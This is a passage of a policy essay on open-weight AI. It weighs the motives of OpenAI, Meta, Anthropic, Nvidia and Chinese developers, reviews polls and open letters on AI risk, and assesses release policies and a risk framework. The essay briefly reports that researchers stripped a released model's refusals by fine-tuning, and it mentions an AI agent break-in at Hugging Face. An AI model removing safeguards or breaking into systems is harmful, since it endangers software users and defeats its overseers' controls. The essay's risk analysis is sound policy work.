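OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, and has withheld the weights of its leading models ever since. By 2020 safety and revenue both favoured closed models, so we can't infer from the decision which mattered more. The email does rule out the simplest cynical explanation, that OpenAI invented the danger afterwards to justify a commercial choice. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have closed its models if doing so had lost it money.

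OpenAI partly returned to openness in August 2025, when it released the two gpt-oss models. It gave up relatively little by doing so, because it kept selling o3, which was stronger.

OpenAI was also slow to join the July 2026 letter defending open weights. On the day it came out, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had signed it and that both had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

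Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on July 23 that the company "really believe[s] in access", but avoided opposing a ban outright. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just been required to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic had recently lost two models to a government order.

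Signing didn't oblige OpenAI to publish anything. About three weeks later, Brockman warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. He could oppose a ban and still worry about particular models without contradicting himself, but Anthropic was being criticised for a similar position.

### Meta's promises and releases

Zuckerberg made his best-known case for open models in July 2024, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. As Nolan recounts, he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and said it would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said openly that Meta didn't depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't reduce its revenue as it would for a closed developer. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported sceptics' view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to break the field open with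 a free model.

Both explanations could be true, and neither is an objection to what Zuckerberg said about power. He had also qualified his position in 2024, when he told a podcast that a significant change in what models could do might make it unsafe to release them. His July 2025 warning that Meta must be careful about what it open-sourced was therefore less of a reversal than it looked.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on April 8, 2026, but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include open models.

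By then Meta was also selling access to its models, so Zuckerberg's remark about Llama and revenue no longer described the company as well. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* puts the price of the August version at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, with a steep discount for customers who let Meta train on their data.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open Muse model, on August 10, alongside Zuckerberg's essay on the balance of power. The model has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache licence, and Meta distilled it from its larger Muse models, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It can run on a personal computer. In a video that day, Zuckerberg promised "even bigger models", Reuters reported. The essay was more guarded, and PPC Land pointed to the words "some" and "soon" in its commitment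 to resume open releases.

Meta made one specific promise, to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that Meta had launched that model just five days earlier with closed weights. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and wouldn't say whether it would ever publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

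Meta kept the specific promise on October 15, a little over nine weeks after making it, by releasing Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by quite some margin. Without it and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Under what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", many developers can use the model for free.

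Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Three days earlier, it had introduced a better model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). There is no sign that Meta has changed this practice since. In Raschka's December 3 comparison of open-weight models, the best American one was Amazon's Ergo.

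In August, Zuckerberg said the most dangerous course was for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Selling access to a closed model doesn't quite contradict that, but he argued for open weights in 2024, and Meta no longer follows that argument with its best model.

His August essay, as quoted by PPC Land, contains a good commercial reason for this: "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta published Muse Spark 1.2's weights ten weeks after launching the model, when it had two newer models that it kept closed. The delay also gave Meta time for the extra safety training it says it added for the open version, so the timing fits either a commercial or a safety motive.

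The October release was still more costly for Meta than publishing Llama had been, because Together AI, Fireworks and other hosts can now compete with Meta to sell a model that it also sells. Meta can afford this better than most companies, because it took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. But it also spent $31.08 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter of 2026 and had only $784 million of free cash flow left, so it has more reason to charge for its models than in 2024. Fortune (2026) interpreted the return to openness partly as an effort to regain momentum and reassure investors. Even so, Meta could have broken its promise if it cared only about revenue from models.

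### Anthropic and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Its conduct has been more consistent than OpenAI's or Meta's, but this is weak evidence of sincerity, because withholding the weights fits both its stated beliefs about safety and its commercial interests.

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the accusation spread in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't denied it himself, but the alleged remark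 was unrecorded and reported second-hand, so it is poor evidence whether or not he denies it.

Amodei had already given his strongest answer in the July statement that Anthropic published. He opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models while acknowledging that it "would protect US AI companies from competition". Because this position went against his company's commercial interest, it is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to outlaw its free competitors. However, he made the statement after days of public criticism, when supporting a ban would also have had disadvantages.

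The three measures he does support are harder to assess. Controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, with little apparent harm to Anthropic. Anthropic's own models would have to pass mandatory testing, but the requirement would burden developers who publish weights more, since a closed developer can fix many failures by adding filters on its servers. Anthropic's interest in these proposals doesn't make them wrong, because a test for biological risk is worth having if the risk is real, regardless of who profits from it.

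Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) lists several losses Anthropic has suffered because of its caution. The clearest came in February 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted the company in a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused the Pentagon even though it could see that refusing so large a customer was risky. This is good evidence that it will give up business for a principle, but the principle in this case was unrelated to open weights.

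The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is less useful as evidence of Anthropic's motives. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count that found five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Critics said that so many warnings had helped to provoke the government's order. If they are right, the warnings were terrible marketing, but that doesn't tell us much about why Anthropic gave them, because it probably didn't expect to lose its newest models for 18 days.

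Anthropic's decision in April to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders is more relevant here. The company gave up sales of its strongest model because it considered the model dangerous, which is roughly what it asks open developers to do. It also got a lot of publicity for building such a model.

Anthropic is doing well, whatever it has given up for its principles. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Axios thinks Anthropic's caution helped establish its lead. If customers such as banks prefer a cautious supplier, caution is partly good business, which makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic's caution is a sacrifice or an investment.

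### Nvidia and Microsoft: free models and paid computing

People who run a model also need computing. Economists call two products that people use together complements, and a company that sells one of them usually gains when the other becomes cheaper. Suppose a customer with $100 to spend on AI pays $40 for the model and $60 for computing (invented figures again). If the model becomes free, the same $100 buys two-thirds more computing.

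Nvidia has another reason to like open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its biggest customers, but Forlini notes that frontier labs want to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Companies that run open models could eventually replace those labs as Nvidia's main customers. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the July letter in his first post on X, he wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Nvidia sells chips for both, but doesn't give away its chip designs.

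Microsoft's interests are more mixed. It published the letter on its own website, and it rents out computing through its cloud service, one of four places where Meta offered Muse Spark Open's weights for download. But it is also a major investor in OpenAI, and open models push down OpenAI's prices. Google, which signed late, also has mixed interests because it sells both cloud computing and closed models. Anyone who attributes these signatures to self-interest has to specify which interest, because self-interest could explain a refusal to sign just as easily.

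Smaller signatories were sometimes more candid. Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put pressure on prices, "something we would all welcome" given how much companies spend on AI.

By the standard applied to Anthropic, Nvidia's support for open weights is weak evidence that they are safe, because Nvidia would probably have signed whether or not open models help defenders more than attackers. It is hard to find a statement by Nvidia on the subject that lost it a sale. Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, did better. After its break-in, it declined to use the refusals it had met as an argument against closed models' safeguards.

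### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Chinese developers also give public-spirited reasons for openness, such as Z.ai's argument about small security teams. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a broader case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, a week before Huang's letter. Lichtenberg reports that Xi called for "a symphony of global cooperation" rather than a solo by one country, and offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places. Analysts interpreted part of the speech as criticism of American export controls.

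Outsiders infer other motives from the developers' circumstances. A foreign bank that won't send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers. Chinese companies are short of chips, but foreign hosts can serve a published model on their own hardware. Free models may also win China influence in countries that can't afford American ones. These guesses are plausible, but no internal evidence like Sutskever's email is available from a Chinese company to confirm them.

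Recent moves such as Moonshot's licence terms for large hosts and DeepSeek's price rise suggest that the companies want to earn more from models they publish. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, much as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2.

The export restrictions on new models that Beijing was reportedly considering in July would sit badly with Xi's speech.

Z.ai acted slightly against its own interest when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skill, since the company makes its name by publishing. But its reason for the delay was also a boast about the model's ability. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as marketing should treat Z.ai's the same way.

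### The dispute over distillation

On distillation, nearly every company's opinion matches its place in the market. Amodei wants a crackdown, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. Zuckerberg wants to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes him, and Meta has struggled to keep up with the labs it would be observing. The July letter also defends distillation as a legitimate research technique. OpenAI signed it, despite its own terms against distilling its models into competing ones. (The letter leaves room for this, since it accepts that contracts and targeted laws can deal with abuses.)

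Axios notes that critics call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement makes it fair to ask why Anthropic may train models on other people's work but others may not use Claude's outputs the same way, but it isn't evidence about whether distillation shortens the capability lag, or by how many months.

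## Surveys and signed statements

Executives on both sides of this dispute say they are acting for the public. Polls can measure whether the public wants what they offer, and most Americans want more caution than the companies have shown. In a democracy that preference matters even if the fears behind it turn out to be mistaken, but it can't establish whether a model is dangerous.

### Whether to build superhuman AI

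The Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation that Aguirre heads, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The full results are in its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The questionnaire used the term "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

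Of those polled, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, the institute reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute adds the first two groups to get 64%, but more than half of these people would accept superhuman AI if it were shown to be safe and controllable.

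Before answering, respondents read that supporters expected "enormous benefits", that critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. For respondents who had never considered the subject, this may have been most of what they knew about it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that polled 2,444 American adults about AI risk, warned that questions like these can produce "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

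Respondents to the poll could also support more than one approach. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support and an immediate pause got 64%, so at least 37% supported both. Among people who said they worked in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

Asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66% of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason and, oddly, 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too unlikely to count. But the scale ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", so someone who meant that extinction would be very bad could easily have ticked the wrong end.

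### Whether AI is moving too fast

Polls about the pace of AI agree fairly well. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026, and asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter about the right pace. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

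Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll in which 63% said "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". The overall share saying "too quickly" was similar in September's AP-NORC poll, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while only about 3% of the AP-NORC sample fell outside the three main answers. Among people who gave a view, the share saying "too quickly" fell from 75% in February to 66% in September. The drop might be real, or undecided people might have picked the middle answer when pressed. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May.

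Pew has asked another question in the same words for years, which makes it better evidence of a trend. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of that rise came before 2025, and the figure was already 50% in June 2025.

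None of these questions mentions superintelligence. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job, a child's homework or a nearby data centre. A government can't tell from the answers which models to restrict, or whether to restrict any.

The samples also differ in quality. AP-NORC draws on a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, whereas many cheaper polls use panels of volunteers. The Future of Life Institute reports a margin of error of 2.2 points, the textbook figure for a perfectly random sample of 2,000. AP-NORC reports 2.9 points for a slightly larger sample. The institute's margin is probably too small, since it also had to weight its sample to match the population.

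### What people choose when the alternatives change

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the clearest measure of how much a question's design matters. The institute, which campaigns for caution, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10–11, 2026. It asked them to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
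|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Campaigners and opponents could truthfully give different figures for the share of voters who would choose a ban, 63% and 21% respectively. The institute interprets the 63% as mostly rejecting the lack of rules, and the second row supports that interpretation.

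Other questions in the survey asked whether people agreed with a statement, without offering an alternative. The institute found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and neither of these mentioned a drawback.

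The 86% result on the off switch is weak evidence that a large majority opposes publishing frontier models, even though a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The question didn't specify who would control the switch or how it would work, and nobody told respondents that it might rule out models they could run at home. They might answer very differently if asked about that trade-off.

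Some pollsters mention a drawback of caution in their questions, usually losing ground to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter regulation in April 2026. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The first result is more informative because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose being careful. All the polls cited here surveyed only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in China, where companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

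### Polls about publishing weights

Very few polls have asked about open models. In one from September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The remaining 30% did neither. The institute considered asking about "weights" but decided that most people wouldn't know the word.

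"Open source" has problems of its own. Programmers associate it with free software they use every day, while other people may have no idea what it means. Most downloadable models don't qualify as open source anyway. In reporting a later poll by the institute, from June 2024, TIME described the issue as whether companies may release the "source code" of powerful models, which isn't what developers of open-weight models mainly publish. (The magazine said that voters might be broadly sceptical, but gave no figure.)

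A pollster could ask about the open release of AI models in at least three ways. Should companies be allowed to make their AI models open source? Should they be allowed to make powerful AI freely downloadable by anyone? Should people be able to run AI on their own computers, without a company seeing what they type? The first question tests whether people like the term "open source", the second makes them think of criminals, and the third makes them think of privacy. I expect the second to get the least support.

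Measuring the difference would require giving each version to a random part of the same sample. The institute's June 2026 survey suggests it could be large. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails, even though the wording of the ban stayed the same.

In the TIME poll, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The question described this approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. That wording assumes a published model would help such groups. Supporters of open weights don't want to arm terrorists either, but they dispute how much it would help.

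The 2023 result is weak evidence about opinion today. It predates DeepSeek's R1 and the attack on Hugging Face, and most Americans then had no reason to care whether a model's weights were public.

### Forecasts by AI researchers

Question wording can sway experts too, though it should sway them less than the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%.

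Some researchers in the survey estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecasts are also unstable over time. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date for tasks was 2060.

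About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The same person can think a good outcome likely and still consider a one-in-ten chance of extinction intolerable.

The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If we take 45% as a rough middle figure for the respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, the share among everyone contacted could range from about 7%, if none of the nonrespondents would have agreed, to about 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but worried researchers might have been keener to answer, or might have been too busy, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

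At least a thousand published researchers in the survey put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, so it isn't only a few eccentrics, or only people selling closed models, who take the risk seriously. The survey is much less useful as a forecast, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting the 2040s, and the answers came three years before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The public expected superhuman AI sooner. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% of Americans thought it would arrive within five years, though they had just read that the last step might take weeks.

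### The Statement on Superintelligence

A signed statement is weaker evidence of how common an opinion is than a survey. Organisers seek out people who agree, and nobody counts those who read the statement and chose not to sign. It does show that the signatories were willing to endorse its wording in public.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers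 and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

Polls and expert surveys would be the obvious way to check whether the two conditions had been met, but the statement doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. Based on the figures above, neither condition is close to being met, though most of the public wants proof of safety and could change its mind if that proof were provided.

The statement doesn't mention model weights. A person could sign it and still want developers to publish the weights of every model short of superintelligence. The prohibition would apply equally to open and closed companies.

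### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signers work at the leading AI companies and know more about unreleased models than nearly anyone else. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They are not calling for a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says they want help building the tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

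The statement appeared on July 28, 2026, and had 1,324 signers by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. A first-day copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Google has far more staff than Anthropic, so the request was much more popular, or much better advertised, at Anthropic. The list can't show what share of the industry agrees.

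The statement shows that people at competing companies share a worry about how fast AI could improve once it does the research itself. Staff who benefit from rapid progress have some reason to keep quiet about this worry, so their statement is better evidence than a warning about a competitor's model. But it isn't free of self-interest, because the leading companies would keep their lead if every company slowed down together.

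Slowing down would also be difficult if it left out developers who publish weights. If open-weight models are five months behind and the closed companies stop work for three months, open developers who keep going at the same speed will be only two months behind at the end. They might slow down a little without new closed models to distil. The signers call for "frontier-wide" pacing, which would need the agreement of companies in China. Four days before the statement, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had published their letter in defence of open weights. OpenAI signed that letter and its chief scientist signed the statement, which is consistent only if open developers can be persuaded to slow down too.

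### The statement against Anthropic

In the 2023 poll on open sourcing, 68% of voters believed that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public. The non-profit Center for AI Safety wants people to stop believing this of Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says the company warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

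The timing didn't stop the sale. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They also report that the statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety.)

Parts of the statement can be checked. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's claim that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's own executives have said that self-improving AI could be dangerous, and the company is trying to build more capable models. Whether this makes it reckless depends on the old question of whether a careful company improves a race by joining it, which a thousand signatures can't settle. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. It criticizes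 Anthropic for being the only one that presents itself as a safety company, which is no reason to think that Anthropic is more dangerous than the others.

The signers have varied backgrounds and views on AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, and Casper, who has studied how easily people can remove safeguards from open-weight models. Other signers include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which depends on open models; Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

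Such a range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But these people agree about Anthropic without agreeing on what should replace its approach. The statement accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge that people could sign for opposite reasons. According to Constantin, the center complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Sacks, who has made a similar charge of self-interest, thinks the rules Anthropic wants are too strict.

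## Release policies and laws tried so far

The people who signed the statement against Anthropic don't agree on what should replace its approach. Developers have tried several options between publishing a frontier model's weights and keeping the model closed. Governments have passed or proposed rules on open weights and superintelligence. Most of these efforts are less than two years old.

### Trusted access

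Trusted access means giving a model, or its riskier functions, only to vetted users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme. Both companies make organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The defenders in Anthropic's scheme found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before an open-weight model could do comparable work. No other policy described here has such a concrete result. But the total doesn't show how many flaws were fixed or how many attacks the head start prevented. Measuring the prevented attacks would require comparing the members' software with similar software whose makers had no access.

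This policy puts defenders who aren't on the list at a disadvantage. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may never apply, even if thousands of companies depend on the project.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it offered an alternative called "Open Source Shield." Baptista and Chen report that the scheme would audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, Axios reported. We can't rank the two schemes by the number of flaws found, because that depends on how much compute each company spent and where it looked.

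### Delayed release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, until August 28, 2026. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (Noze, 2026) gives the date as August 25. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

The two-week delay gave the makers of Firefox and Chrome time for about two rounds of fixes, if they had access to the model or its findings. Some companies had already had access to Mythos Preview, a similarly skilled model, for about four months, so the delay lengthened their head start by roughly a tenth. Small security teams without Mythos, the group Z.ai said it wanted to help, had the most to gain from early access, but at first only selected partners got it.

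The delay was also meant to give Z.ai time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before it had finished the tests, so it probably didn't expect them to stop the release. Despite the stronger safeguards, Anthropic's researchers removed the published model's refusals on their first attempt.

Z.ai also said that only verified users would get GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions. It can enforce this restriction on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights gets those functions too. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

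A delay like this is a small burden for the developer, and it helps somewhat if defenders use the time. It would help more if the developer set the release date after seeing the test results.

### Smaller models and research access

A developer can also publish a small model and keep its best one closed. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Meta with Muse Glimmer. Users could run the small models privately at low cost, and the companies kept selling access to stronger ones.

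Z.ai combined this policy with its delay. While still withholding GLM-5.3's weights, it published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. *Beyond the Binary* points out that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and it makes little sense to regulate them all alike. But developers keep making models of a given size more capable. A size limit that allowed only harmless models in 2024 could allow dangerous ones in 2027, so a policy of publishing small models still needs tests of what they can do.

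Hosted research access lets outsiders study a model in depth while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Tse and colleagues say a proper audit requires access to the weights and internal computations, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers also avoids a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

This arrangement provides only one of the benefits of publication. A hospital can't run the model on its own machines, and the developer still chooses its critics and can end their access.

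### A risk framework applied to GLM-5.3

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, tries to help developers choose between these options. It adapts an earlier framework that assumed the developer would stay in control of the model. GLM-5.3 came out before it, so Z.ai couldn't have followed the finished text, but the framework itself presents that release as an example of good practice. This is how the release compares with its six stages:

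| Stage | What the framework asks for | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risks | List the misuse and accidents that publishing the weights could make more likely | Z.ai named hacking |
| 2. Set thresholds | Decide what risk is unacceptable, with a lower limit for open weights | None in the model card |
| 3. Analyse risks | Compare the model with existing ones, attack its safeguards, and give auditors full access | Comparisons and partner tests, but no tampering test or full-access audit in the model card |
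| 4. Evaluate risks | Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Staged release, with no zone given |
| 5. Reduce risks | Filter training data, build lasting safeguards and document the model | Trained refusals, plus filters and monitoring on Z.ai's servers |
| 6. Govern | Assign responsibility, plan for incidents and disclose remaining risk | Test scores, but no statement of remaining risk in the model card |

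In the second stage, which is the vaguest, Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society could cope. They divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own. A developer has to plan for all four groups at once because the stronger ones can supply the weaker ones with unprotected copies.

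All this is sensible, but the framework recommends a "holistic judgment" and gives no formula for combining the four, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about GLM-5.3.

The third stage sets the amount of testing by comparing the model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one that equals them needs only standard tests. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them, so it belongs in either group, depending on the test. Using the higher score seems safer, because nobody can take the weights back after release.

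Tse and colleagues also call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before publishing a model. OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss a year before GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai's model card describes its coding and hacking tests in detail, down to the time limits, but reports no attempt to remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on such an attempt after the release. Z.ai could have done the same during its two-week delay and published the result.

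The fourth stage sorts models into zones. The developer can release a green model in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow model needs safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms, along with a restricted or staged release. The developer suspends release of a red model. GLM-5.3's two-week delay fits the yellow zone, and Tse and colleagues use it to illustrate a staged release. But once the last stage is over, everyone has the same files as after an immediate release. Under the framework, the remaining risk then depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training. Z.ai therefore needed evidence that it would, or a reason to accept the risk if it didn't, such as that attackers would soon have had something equivalent anyway or that defenders would gain more. The model card includes no such evidence and neither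 of these reasons.

The fifth stage of the framework gives priority to safeguards that take effect before the model learns anything dangerous. Z.ai had less opportunity to use such safeguards because it built GLM-5.3 on an existing base model and deliberately trained it to find software flaws. Of the protections Z.ai added, only the trained refusals came with the download.

Under the framework, Z.ai should have published a tampering test, an audit by people with full access, and an explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable. But the framework is voluntary, and the company that wants to publish a model decides which zone the model belongs in. If a published model later turns out to be red, the framework provides only "ecosystem-level responses", such as action by hosting platforms. By then, people may have made many copies. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads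 in a month.

### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

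The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them adversarially, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

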